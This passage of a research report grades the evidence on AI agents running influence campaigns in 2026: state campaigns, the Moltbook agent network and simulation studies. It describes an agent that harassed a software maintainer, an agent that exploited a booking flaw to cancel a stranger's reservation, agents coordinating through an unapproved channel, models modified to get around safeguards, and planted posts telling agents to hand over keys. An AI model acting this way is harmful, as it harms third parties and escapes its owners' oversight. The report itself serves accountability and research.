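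Hundreds of agents set up the accounts, filled them with posts about politics and current events, and coordinated their interactions. The Express Tribune also calls the campaigns "relatively crude". That is compatible with the officials' claim, since an agent can carry out every stage of an operation badly. But the summaries don't include how many agents each campaign used or how often people corrected them.

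Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told the Times that agents can blend in and look more like human users, and that campaigns led by them will probably become more common. Crichton was speaking about agents in general. The claim that agents ran these state-backed campaigns rests mainly on officials the Times did not name.

### The Iranian network in Meta's data

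Three weeks before the Times investigation, Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) described an Iranian network that looks very much like the one the Times found. Meta said it removed 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts from Iran that targeted the United States. Their operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. They used these personas to manage meme accounts and to tag journalists and politicians, hoping that some would produce content with them. The posts attacked Republicans and commented on immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts.

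The Times reported that nearly 80,000 people followed the Iranian campaign's accounts, which also posed as Americans in major cities, posted memes, tagged journalists and politicians, and criticised Republicans. The two descriptions very probably refer to the same network, judging by their matching details.

If the inference is right, the two sources disagree about how much the software did, or at least about how much they were willing to say. Meta says that AI generated "some" of the content, but not that agents opened the accounts, chose whom to tag or replied to anyone. In its chapter on security, it says it has not yet seen threat actors use agentic AI "extensively at scale". A few hundred agents running crude campaigns might not meet that description, so both sources could be correct. But Meta devoted part of the same report to networks that had automated their work, and there it used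 an Israeli company as its example and did not present the Iranian network as a case of automation.

This has at least three possible explanations. In Meta's data, an agent using a browser may look much like an employee using one. US intelligence agencies may have had access to the operators' systems or messages, which would be better evidence than anything Meta holds, though outsiders can't check it. Or the agents may have worked mostly on X and TikTok, where Meta has no data. A weakness of the last explanation is that the 79,400 followers Meta reported were all on Instagram, so if the Times used the same figure, it was describing the Instagram accounts as agent-run too.

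The network's size does not help decide between them. At the rate in the tram example, 35 accounts would need 105 messages a day, which one person could type in three and a half hours. An Iranian office could have run this network by hand, using an image generator for the memes.

The network found an audience, unlike most of the operations that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed. Its Instagram accounts averaged about 2,560 followers each. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that the campaign had "moderate" reach and "meaningful but limited" engagement (*Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*, 2026). The operators also sent direct messages to prominent politicians and news outlets to propose collaborations, without success. Meta shared its information with US law enforcement.

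The follower count is weak evidence that anyone found the personas convincing, because people follow a meme account for the memes and may never wonder who runs it. The personas did have to persuade people when they wrote to politicians and editors, and those attempts failed. The follower count also does not show an effect on the US midterm elections in November, since the accounts were active in the first half of the year and people can follow an account without changing their vote.

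Recorded Future (2026), a threat-intelligence company, judged that AI had "almost certainly" sped up Iran's production of propaganda and extended the reach of its information campaigns. This supports the view that Iranian operators use AI heavily. It doesn't show whether a person or an agent ran the 35 accounts, because AI would probably speed up production in either case.

### Automated comments for paying clients

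The clearest example of automation that Meta reported is an influence-for-hire network that originated in Israel. Meta removed the network's 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. The network targeted France, the United Kingdom, Australia, Iran, Togo, Gabon, Angola and the United States, and Meta thinks it probably worked for several clients. About 248,000 accounts followed one or more of its Instagram accounts, and 32,500 followed its Pages.

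The operators called their method "Mother-Child". The mother accounts posed as local news sources, religious organisations, civic brands and political activists. Clusters of cheaper fake accounts, the children, commented on the mothers' posts to make them look popular and reach more people. The operators connected the children to a commercial AI platform through its programming interface, and the platform's model wrote comments that fitted each post.

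In this case the numbers do suggest automation. If 1,259 accounts each left ten comments a day, and each comment took a minute to type, the typing would take about 210 hours a day. Meta doesn't publish the number of comments, but even a tenth of that work would occupy two or three full-time employees.

But the software seems to have had few choices to make. A child account that comments under its mother account's posts doesn't need to decide which conversation to join, and it rarely needs to persuade a hostile stranger. The model generated the wording, and the operators had arranged the rest. People also appear to have designed the brands and chosen the messages, which differed by country. The network attacked municipal election candidates in France, published partisan content in Togo and Gabon, and spread anti-immigrant material in France, Britain and Australia. A small cluster also posted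 about the New York mayoral campaign in local Facebook groups. Those accounts were dealing with real residents, but Meta doesn't say how they picked the groups or whether they answered replies.

The 2025 service that Anthropic found had about a tenth as many accounts as the newer network, but it was more autonomous in one respect, because its model also decided how each persona responded to strangers' posts.

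Meta presents the Israeli network as part of a trend towards "industrialized" workflows, in which operators build AI into systems that produce, adapt and distribute content "with minimal human intervention per unit of output". The Jerusalem Post ended this quotation at "intervention", which changes its meaning. The full wording describes productivity, but readers of the shortened version could easily think it describes systems that run alone. If one employee spends an eight-hour day supervising a system that publishes 100,000 comments, each comment gets less than a third of a second of human attention, yet a person has been in charge all day. Meta also wrote that operators were "experimenting" with such tools.

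The other two trends in Meta's report concern the personas. One is that operators now combine AI-generated text, pictures and video in a single invented person. Meta's example is the International Burke Institute, the Russian front that OpenAI exposed in August and told Meta about. On Instagram, the institute's invented analysts and former officials spoke to the camera in videos. The effort attracted very few followers, with about 200 accounts on its Pages and another 200 or so on Instagram.

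The other trend is that AI video has become good enough for routine use. A network that Meta attributes to ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by Moscow's city government, targeted Armenia's parliamentary election in June 2026. Its videos kept each persona's face consistent with the profile photo, which would previously have taken a lot of manual work. Both trends make personas easier to build, but they don't show who runs them afterwards.

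Meta identified generative AI in every covert network described in its report, so the use of AI no longer distinguishes one operation from another. A network that Meta linked to a Ukrainian expatriate in Bulgaria combined AI-written content with older methods of distribution. Its 88 accounts targeted ten countries, and its fake news sites published distinct articles written by language models under the names of invented journalists. One cluster of accounts posted identical messages in quick succession, which Meta took as a sign of scripting. About 500 accounts followed the network on Instagram.

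Meta says it found all these networks by examining behaviour, technical signals and links between accounts, and that these methods still work against operators who use AI.

### IntelEye and the Israeli election

The strongest evidence of agents in the Times investigation comes from IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company that admits to using them. Its founders previously worked at NSO Group, the maker of the Pegasus spyware. According to the Times, IntelEye used DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, to run fake accounts that commented on Israel's 2026 election. Some supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him.

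IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, told the newspaper that the company "does not operate influence campaigns" and had used DeepSeek for defensive research, to learn how people could misuse poorly protected models and to improve detection. Sellek said IntelEye bought 10,000 social media accounts and gave autonomous agents control of them, but only about 1,000 were operational. The agents left comments on posts to increase engagement and were not very successful.

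These figures explain why reports of the network's size vary. The Jerusalem Post gives roughly 1,000 accounts, while The Express Tribune and ChinaTechNews' *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) refer to thousands. IntelEye bought these accounts rather than having its agents create them. ChinaTechNews' headline describes thousands of accounts created by agents and links them to Iran and China, but its article gives a figure in the thousands only for IntelEye's campaign.

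People obtained the accounts, and agents wrote and posted the comments. Somebody at the company presumably chose the election as the subject and decided that the accounts should take both sides. Sellek's description doesn't make clear how often employees stepped in after handing over control.

Posting for and against the same politician is odd for a company with a political client. It fits the research explanation reasonably well, but it would also fit an attempt to make the accounts look like a varied crowd, or a demonstration for future customers. The Intercept (2024) reported that IntelEye was doing direct, offensive intelligence work and supporting the Israeli government's war effort, though descriptions of the results conflicted. This history is only a reason for caution, because a company that does offensive work can also run a defensive experiment.

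IntelEye did not tell the platforms beforehand, which makes its research explanation harder to accept, and Sellek conceded that it should have told them. Meta said it had detected and removed most of the accounts, and called the activity a coordinated effort to create inauthentic accounts across several platforms. The Israelis who read the comments had no way of knowing that they may have been part of an experiment.

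IntelEye's admission that it used agents matters more to the question of autonomy than its motive does. An operator knows whether it used agents, and IntelEye took a risk by saying so because fake accounts break the platforms' rules. It also had a reason to exaggerate, since a company that studies the misuse of AI benefits if the misuse looks alarming. But Sellek said the agents performed poorly, which a company trying to impress people would have been more likely to leave out.

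IntelEye's network and the for-hire network in Meta's August report had different targets, although both had around a thousand working accounts. Meta lists eight countries that the for-hire network targeted, and Israel is not among them.

Ettinger (2026), in *Ben-Gvir’s secret online army*, reports on a second network in the Israeli election. The watchdog group FakeReporter found more than 100 fake profiles promoting the far-right party Otzma Yehudit and attacking its rivals and allies, and linked them to the office of the party's campaign manager. The profiles had AI-generated pictures and left many comments that repeated one or two points in different words. The researchers thought this uniformity raised a reasonable suspicion that AI was operating the accounts.

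The comments are weak evidence that AI ran the accounts. A model asked for 50 versions of one insult would produce comments like these, but so would a few party workers with a list of talking points. A hundred profiles are also few enough for people to manage. The AI-generated pictures show that software helped to build the personas, but the evidence doesn't establish that it also ran them.

### China and the GoLaxy documents

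The Times investigation, *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts*, gives the least detail on China. It reports only that, according to officials, the Chinese campaign experimented with the same basic approach of combining agents with open models. It doesn't specify the number of accounts or the audience, or describe the posts. Meta's August report adds no details about the campaign, because none of the networks it describes originated in China.

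More detailed evidence of Chinese plans had appeared in August 2025, when Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University wrote in a New York Times essay about 399 pages of leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The documents describe a system called GoPro that would collect what people post online, build psychological profiles of them, and write messages to suit each profile. Lifelike personas would deliver the messages and adjust them as people responded. The system drew on DeepSeek's technology.

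As described, this is close to an AI swarm, since it has personas that share a purpose and adapt to individual people. The documents also describe work on Hong Kong when the 2020 national security law was introduced and on Taiwan before its 2024 election. They show that GoLaxy had gathered profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied to the Times that it had built a bot network or done any work on Hong Kong or elections.

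The profiles are good evidence that the company collected data about Americans, but they don't show that a persona ever contacted one of them. The passages about Hong Kong and Taiwan are stronger evidence of actual operations, though they are still a seller's account of its own work. Even if the company used an earlier system in Hong Kong, that wouldn't prove that the adaptive personas worked, because the 2020 campaign took place years before DeepSeek released a model.

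Officials attributed the Chinese campaign they described in 2026 only to state-backed actors. The campaign and GoLaxy's design both involve Chinese models and automated personas, but any connection between them is a guess.

Two Six Technologies, a US defence contractor that tracks foreign influence, concluded that Russian and Chinese operators of inauthentic accounts on X were "not widely adopting AI agents" to create accounts. It found that these accounts halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. The number of active accounts ranged from 5,000 to 11,000 for each country, with no major increase. The company also concluded that the operators were probably using AI to write better posts.

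This is useful evidence against a surge in agent-run accounts, but it can't rule out a Chinese experiment, because five hundred new accounts would be hard to notice in a total that already varies by thousands. The figures also cover only accounts that the company had recognised as inauthentic. The fall in posting could mean that operators had not automated their accounts, or that they had learned to make them behave more like ordinary users, who don't post very much.

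### What open-weight models changed

An operator can also modify an open-weight model. US officials told the Times that developers had done this to the Chinese models so that the agents could get around safeguards. The Jerusalem Post's summary refers to safeguards that verify users and prevent manipulation. A modified model may stop refusing to write propaganda or fill in a sign-up form under a false name, but the platform can still reject the form or delete the account. About nine in ten of IntelEye's purchased accounts were not operational, a problem that choosing a different model could not fix.

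*AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* cites security researcher Kyle Chan, who argued that open models could create a new level of autonomy compared with the closed systems of OpenAI and Anthropic. The documented cases support a narrower claim, that agents could run for longer between human interventions if their model never refused requests. Refusals bring people back into the process, as they did for the operator of the Malaysian election platform. But being downloadable doesn't in itself make a model more autonomous, and the agent that impersonated an Iranian activist ran on Claude, a closed model.

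Operators don't need open models to automate a large network. Meta says the Israeli for-hire company sent its comments through an AI platform's interface, which suggests that another company was hosting the model. Other Iranian operators used ChatGPT and Claude in the same year. The main difference so far is that the public has only officials' word about the Iranian and Chinese agents, with no developer's logs. Whether governments should restrict open-weight models because of this belongs in the discussion of capability thresholds.

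### Grading the claims of autonomy

A source can be reliable about one part of an operation but provide no evidence about another. Meta has the best available data on how many accounts existed and who followed them, but it has to infer what was controlling them. A leaked document shows what a company planned or wanted others to believe. A named expert is publicly accountable for a judgement, but that judgement may be about the technology in general. An unnamed official may have seen the decisive evidence, but readers can't check. The grades below apply only to the claim that software ran accounts or made choices.

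| Claim | Type of source | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Agents controlled IntelEye's accounts | Named operator; Meta confirms removing most of the accounts | Good for the use of agents, poor for how closely staff supervised them |
| Software wrote and posted comments for the Israeli for-hire network | Platform data | Good for automation, poor for autonomy |
| Agents ran every stage of the Iranian campaign | Unnamed officials; Meta's data confirm a very similar network but mention no agents | Fair at best |
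| Agents ran a Chinese campaign | Unnamed officials, with few details | Poor |
| GoLaxy designed personas that adapt to individuals | Leaked documents | Good for the design, poor for its use |
| Open models allow greater autonomy | Named expert | Plausible, but a judgement about potential |
| AI operated the Otzma Yehudit profiles | Watchdog's inference from similar comments | Poor |

The claim about Iran would be the easiest to support with more evidence. Officials could confirm whether the 35 accounts that Meta removed are the ones they meant, and describe one decision that an agent made without human input, such as which journalist to tag. For the claim about China, they would first have to identify some accounts.

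## Agents with accounts of their own: Moltbook and the matplotlib incident

Every account on Moltbook, a social network that opened on 28 January 2026, was supposed to be run by an agent. In the covert campaigns of that year, by contrast, investigators had to work out whether an agent was behind an account. Moltbook's founder, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht, modelled it on the forum site Reddit. Agents could post, comment and vote, while people could only watch.

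A typical Moltbook agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program by Peter Steinberger. According to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, a user gives the program a goal, and it splits the goal into steps, installs the tools it needs and tries to get around obstacles. It runs on the user's own computer. The people who set up these agents are operators in the sense used so far, but "owner" suits them better because many had no campaign to run.

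### How an agent joined Moltbook

To register an agent on Moltbook, its owner first sent it a link to an instruction file. Playbooks, a directory of add-ons for agents, has a copy of an early version. The agent sent the site a name and a short description, and the site returned a claim link and a key, which works like a password for software. The agent passed the link to its owner, who posted a message on X to confirm ownership. Another version of the file, on the add-on site ClawHub, also includes a step in which the owner verifies an email address.

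The file's next instruction was to add Moltbook to the agent's "heartbeat", a routine that wakes an OpenClaw agent at set times. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that agents typically woke at intervals of four hours or more, read the site, posted or commented if their settings led them to, and went dormant. An owner could therefore put an agent on the site with one message to the agent and one post on X, and never check on the agent again.

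Owners still had a lot of influence over what their agents posted. Each agent read a file called SOUL.md, which described its personality and beliefs, and other files that held its routines and memories. The AI security company 10a Labs (2026) calls this "delegated agency" in *When Agents Talk*, because software carries out instructions that a person wrote earlier. Some owners probably wrote precise instructions and others left nearly everything open, but nobody could tell from an agent's posts which its owner had done.

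### Counting agents

By 1 February, Moltbook claimed to have 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz then found that the site had left its database open to anyone who looked at the code of its web pages. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents.

Even that ratio is misleading, because the site did not limit how many accounts anyone could register. Gal Nagli, who leads Wiz's work on exposed systems, wrote on X that he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent, according to eWeek's *Inside Moltbook*. Fortune (2026) later reported that he had registered one million, at a time when the site had 1.6 million accounts. His test may thus have produced between a third and nearly two thirds of all accounts. Without them, the average falls to between 35 and 59 agents per owner. The typical owner may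 have had far fewer, since *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a human as optional, and unclaimed agents would raise the count of agents but not of owners.

After five days, more than nine in ten accounts had never posted. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* counted a little over 124,000 posts, too few for even a tenth of the accounts to have posted once each. Some researchers nevertheless took the number of registered accounts at face value. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes a society of over two million registered agents with "no human users in the interaction loop".

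That last claim was wrong. Anyone with an agent's key could post to the site directly, without using a model, and Moltbook could not check whether an agent had written the post. While the database was open, a stranger could also take any agent's key and post under its name. Wiz edited an existing post to prove that it could. In early February Moltbook added a puzzle that agents had to solve before posting, but 10a Labs notes that people could solve it by hand or give it to a language model.

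People had reasons to pose as agents. Posts in which agents seemed to discover consciousness or declare war on humanity made headlines around the world, and some owners were promoting cryptocurrencies. On 31 January, two accounts probably controlled by one person published 7,179 posts, including 4,999 in a single minute. Most carried the slogan "AI Agents United – No more humans", and a short script could have sent them all.

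### What posting times reveal

Li tried to distinguish agents that ran by themselves from those whose owners kept prompting them. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while one that posts when a person tells it to should post at irregular intervals. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An account with gaps of four, five, three and four hours scores about 0.2. One with gaps of half an hour, half an hour, one hour and 14 hours has the same average gap but scores well over 1.

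Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent scored below 0.5 and 54.8 percent scored above 1.

| What one counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered accounts, 1 February | 1.5 million |
| Accounts that posted by 13 February (10a Labs) | 39,500 |
| Human owners in the database (Wiz) | 17,000 |
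| Accounts with enough posts for the timing test (Li) | 9,838 |
| Accounts with regular timing (Li) | 1,510 |

The last figure is about a thousandth of the first. The timing test also has problems, so the last figure isn't an estimate of how many agents acted alone. An agent can post irregularly because its owner's laptop was closed overnight, and a script can post a person's prepared texts at regular intervals. Even where Li is right that a human intervened, the owner may have typed "post something now" and let the model choose the subject. The 54.8 percent therefore doesn't mean that people wrote more than half of the posts.

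Li tested the method using a 44-hour site outage. Owners had to log their agents in again afterward, so agents with attentive owners should have returned first. In the first six hours after the site came back, 87.7 percent of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. But Li also reports that 47.9 percent of accounts looked autonomous over the first three days, up from 9.2 percent before the shutdown. Li attributes this increase to heartbeat-driven agents returning before the humans did because they needed no manual help, which contradicts the first explanation. Some of the increase may also come from the short window, since Li found that accounts that looked regular over a few days were often irregular over two weeks.

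Timing was more useful for finding accounts run by the same person. Four accounts wrote 32 percent of the comments in Li's main sample, almost all on 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four. Their comments varied more in wording than those of ordinary accounts. This could mean that several people ran them, but one person could also easily produce that variation with a language model.

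Li traced six of Moltbook's famous themes, including the consciousness posts and a mock religion called Crustafarianism, to the first account that raised each one. None of those accounts was clearly autonomous. One theme, agents' habit of writing about "my human", came from the site's instruction file. This is good evidence against the idea that the agents invented these themes by themselves, but weaker evidence that people wrote them. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public traces alone can't show how much humans prompted the agents and how much the agents acted on their own. Li's figures are best read as a rough sorting of accounts, which is consistent with that conclusion.

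### An agent attacks a software volunteer

A single account caused the best-documented harm of this period. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts that programmers download about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun, with its own account on the code-sharing site GitHub, proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. Shambaugh closed the request because the project requires a human who understands any new code, and because the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners to learn on.

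The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words, in which it accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice, insecurity and protecting a "little fiefdom". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), archived by the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh writes that the agent went through his past contributions to make him look like a hypocrite, searched the internet for his personal information and presented invented details as fact. The agent later published an apology and kept submitting code to other projects.

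The post persuaded some of its readers. Shambaugh, its victim, estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. His count was informal, but for few of the influence operations that AI developers exposed in 2026 was there as much evidence that they had persuaded anyone.

### What the owner set and what the agent chose

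The owner came forward anonymously about a week later and described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. Shambaugh published the owner's statement and the agent's SOUL.md file. If both are genuine, they show in unusual detail how the owner and the agent divided the work.

| Step | What the owner's instructions covered | What they left open |
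|---|---|---|
| Finding work | Look for bugs in scientific software and submit fixes | Which project and which bug |
| Blogging | Write often about the work and about exchanges on GitHub | The subject and tone of each post |
| Answering people | Respond without asking the owner | What to say about a rejection |
| Disagreeing | Don't "stand down" if right, and "call things out" | Whether a closed request justified a public attack |
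| Research | Be resourceful and search for answers | Whether to investigate a person |

The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to champion free speech and not to let humans "bully or intimidate" it, but did not tell it to attack anyone. The agent already had a blog and orders to reply on its own, so a rejection was enough to prompt the attack. The instructions made the post more likely but not inevitable, since the file also contained a rule against being an "asshole", which the attack plainly broke.

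The owner may not have written all of those instructions. OpenClaw lets an agent edit its own SOUL.md, and the owner did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared. Spelling mistakes in the "God" line suggest that a human wrote it. The owner also said the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on, so some of its attitudes could have come from other people's agents, although nobody has shown that they did.

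The owner said that they supervised the agent only through messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and claimed not to have read the attack before it appeared. When the agent reported the angry reactions, the owner told it to "act more professional" and left it running for six days after the attack.

Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that its owner ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The last possibility looks unlikely. Shambaugh analyzed the account's GitHub activity and found that it worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack coming eight hours in. The agent also wrote two posts of about a thousand words each faster than a person could have researched and typed them.

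The same evidence is much weaker on whether the owner gave the order. The owner could have done so in one short private message, which would have left no trace on GitHub. The agent had published its own copy of SOUL.md, which matches the owner's apart from some missing lines at the end, but the owner could post to the agent's blog, so the copies are not independent. The agent's own statements do not help either, because in one comment it referred to guidance from its operator and also implied that it had deployed itself. Shambaugh's 75 percent estimate is reasonable, but only the owner's message logs could confirm it.

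### Later cases

Later reports of agents exceeding their instructions seldom include enough first-hand evidence to show what those instructions were. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a message from an OpenClaw agent using an Australian gym's booking site. The agent had found that the site let anyone cancel other people's reservations, tested this on the person at the top of a waiting list, and told its owner that the cancellation "actually went through". The message is good evidence of what the agent did, but without the owner's request we can't tell whether the owner had asked for a better place in the queue by any available means. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test coordinated through a channel that nobody had approved.

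### Accountability without deception

Unlike the covert networks, MJ Rathbun was a single account, and its website identified it as an agent. Shambaugh gave that as the reason for closing the request. Platform rules against covert networks, such as Meta's, would fit this case poorly because those rules depend on the use of false identities.

Shambaugh had no one to hold responsible. He could not find out whose computer the agent was running on, because setting up OpenClaw requires no registration and Moltbook asked only for an X account, which could be anonymous. No single AI company could turn the agent off or see everything it had done, because the owner switched between models from several providers. The agent ceased activity on GitHub only after its owner came forward and Shambaugh asked for it to be shut down.

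Shambaugh contrasts the agent's apology with the response to a mistake by the news site Ars Technica, which covered the incident using quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. Ars Technica admitted the error, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. The agent's apology was worth less because it did not commit anyone to behaving differently.

Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference whether the owner ordered the attack, because easy, untraceable harassment is now possible either way. That is true for the victim, but the difference matters more when choosing a remedy. Existing rules already forbid ordering an agent to harass someone. An owner who never checks on the agent hasn't lied and may have meant no harm, so a rule for that case would have to require supervision or hold owners responsible for whatever their agents publish. Either rule works only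 if the owner can be found, which is why Shambaugh wants agents to carry identification that can be traced to their owners.

On Moltbook, an agent's owner may not be the only person giving it instructions. 10a Labs found 3,378 malicious posts there, about 1.5 percent of the total, including some with instructions for any agent reading them to hand over its keys or install unknown software. 10a Labs did not measure how many agents obeyed. An agent that did could then post for a stranger's purposes from an account that still carried its owner's name.

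## Simulated campaigns run by agents on artificial social networks

In a simulation, researchers build an artificial social network and let language models run the accounts. They write every instruction and log every action, whereas nobody outside Moltbook's user base could see what an agent's owner had told it to do. They can also repeat a campaign with one thing changed, which nobody can do with a real campaign, but the audience includes no people.

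Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 simulated campaigns on artificial social networks. In each, some accounts (called campaign agents here) push a message while the others play ordinary users. The researchers act as the operator.

### Ten agents and a hashtag

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) simulated 50 accounts on a platform modelled on X. Ten campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 accounts had profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these accounts were sympathetic to the campaign and half were opposed. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, ran all 50 accounts for 50 rounds. In each round, an account saw up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half from random others.

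The experiment compared three levels of organisation. In the goal-only version, each campaign agent knew the aim but not who shared it. In the next version, each agent also had a list of its teammates. In the joint-planning version, the agents also met privately every five rounds, read a summary of how their posts had done and made three proposals each. A separate agent then sent the five most popular proposals back as the group's plan. Each version ran ten times.

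They measured coordination mainly by who interacted with whom. A comment or re-share between two campaign agents counted as a one-way link. Density is the share of possible links that were present, and reciprocity measures how often links ran both ways. They also measured how similar the agents' posts were in wording and how much pairs of agents overlapped in the posts they re-shared. On both of these measures, 1 means identical.

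| Measure | Goal only | Teammates named | Joint planning | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of re-shares going to teammates | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 | not applicable |
| Density | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45–0.47 |
| Reciprocity | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.39–0.41 |
| Similarity of posts | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.64 |
| Overlap in what pairs re-shared | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

The best-known finding is that agents coordinated almost as well when they only knew who their teammates were as when they planned together. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), the university's own account, attributes this to "simply telling the bots who their teammates were". But the instructions in the paper's appendix also ordered each agent to coordinate actively with the listed users and added that "Coordination is not optional". Without a version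 that gave the names but no order, the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing one's teammates from the effect of being ordered to help them.

The comparison with joint planning better isolates the effect of the meetings, because those agents had the same instructions plus the meetings. The meetings made their posts more alike and led them to re-share more of the same material, but the network of links between them did not become denser.

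Even the goal-only agents sent 83 percent of their re-shares to teammates they could not identify, compared with about 18 percent if they had chosen accounts at random. The hashtag probably explains most of the gap. Only campaign agents knew it at first, so an agent looking for posts to amplify would mostly have found its teammates' posts. The feed may also explain the similar wording, since *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) reports that the feed made agents' vocabulary converge in another simulation.

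Ten agents can form only 90 one-way links among themselves, and the goal-only agents had already formed about 68, which left little room for improvement. The team therefore also simulated 500 accounts, including 100 campaign agents, for 300 rounds. Density was far lower because each account rarely acted, but it was again higher with named teammates (0.044) than with goals alone (0.028). Joint planning produced a slightly higher density than named teammates (0.048), though in the smaller runs its density had been slightly lower. Smaller models often failed to write usable campaign posts.

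The effects on the simulated audience were weaker. Ordinary users re-shared each campaign post an average of 0.75 times in the goal-only version and 1.19 times with joint planning, but they didn't comment more often, and the campaign didn't reach a broader mix of users. The hashtag appeared in 42 percent of original posts in the goal-only version, 47 percent with named teammates and 54 percent with joint planning. Those percentages seem to include the campaign agents' own posts, so part of the increase may come from the agents using the hashtag more often themselves.

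The hashtag figures may also rest on fewer runs than the paper says. In the preprint of the same title, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran each version of the simulation three times. Most of the coordination figures changed slightly when the team moved to ten runs, as one would expect. The hashtag figures are identical in the preprint and the later paper, down to the standard deviations, so they probably still come from the original three runs.

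### Three ways to push a message

*Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks* (Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues, 2026) compares three campaign workflows on a simulated network of 1,000 accounts. The researchers built the workflows from techniques in DISARM, a catalogue that divides influence operations into standard steps such as "Determine Target Audiences" and "Create Inauthentic Accounts". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the campaign text.

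In the first workflow, narrative release, campaign agents spread a fixed message about immigration through posts and replies. In narrative support, they watched a discussion about China, Europe and the United States, identified its dominant narrative and boosted posts that agreed with it. In counter-narrative reaction, they identified the dominant narrative in a discussion of the war in Ukraine and promoted a competing narrative in replies to posts that expressed the dominant one. The team varied the campaign's share of accounts from zero to 45 percent and ran each setting five times.

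Reach was the share of ordinary users who read at least one campaign message. Narrative release reached more than 80 percent of users only when the campaign controlled 30 percent of the network. Counter-narrative replies reached over 90 percent of users in four of five runs with 4 percent of accounts, about 40 in total. Narrative support also reached most users with few accounts.

The campaigns' reach did not match their persuasive effect. Agreement with the supported narrative was already rising without any campaign, and the campaign added little. Counter-narrative replies had the largest effect, turning a rise in agreement with the original narrative into a fall at every campaign size. Narrative release raised agreement only when the campaign had many accounts, and with few accounts it mainly slowed a decline.

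This ranking may reflect the topics as much as the methods. Each workflow covered a different subject, and a model's position on Ukraine may be easier to change than its position on immigration. Buitrago López and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their conclusions to the scenarios they tested. Running all three workflows on one subject would be an obvious next step.

Their main score for belief change may also miss some changes. At each check, the model answered five questions as a given user. The team normalised the five answers, then compared those from before and after exposure using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. If normalising means scaling the answers to add up to one, as the measure usually requires, a user whose answers all rose from 0.2 to 0.8 would score zero. The charts of average agreement don't have this problem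 and are better evidence for the direction of change.

### IO Factory, from goal to exposure

IO Factory simulates a campaign in ten phases, from setting its goal to measuring its effect. Olejnik and colleagues ran it on OASIS, a simulator of social platforms, with 10,000 ordinary users and 1,000 campaign agents. An AI manager read reports on the campaign's progress and sent the agents private guidance, but could not post. The simulation used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google.

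The researchers tested two campaigns. One was meant to increase both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and the other was meant to reduce trust in public institutions. They ran each campaign 13 times and matched each run with another that had the same users but no manager or campaign agents.

The system records every step between a campaign agent's post and a change in someone's belief. Fixed software first checks whether the current phase allows the post. The post may then appear in a user's feed, and the user may encounter it. If so, a language model acting as a judge rates how relevant and persuasive the post is, which way it points and how confident the rating is. A formula then updates the user's belief on a scale from 0 to 10:

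change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × user's update weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × judge's confidence

Suppose a user rates public institutions at 6 and reads a hostile post. If persuasiveness is 0.5, trust is 0.4, the update rate is 0.1, confidence is 0.8 and the other two weights are 1 (all invented values), the rating falls by 0.016, to 5.984. The repetition weight can reduce the post's effect when the user sees it again.

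The researchers calculated each campaign's effect by subtracting the average change in the matching run without it from the average change in the campaign run. Trust in Russia rose by 0.130 points more with the campaign than without it, and support for eating insects by 0.132. Trust in institutions fell by 0.336 points more. These shifts were 1.3 to 3.4 percent of the scale, after an average of roughly 50 to 60 processed exposures per user. The institutions campaign had more effect partly because about 90 percent of its processed exposures changed a belief, compared with about a third or less in the other campaigns. It also widened the spread of opinion among users.

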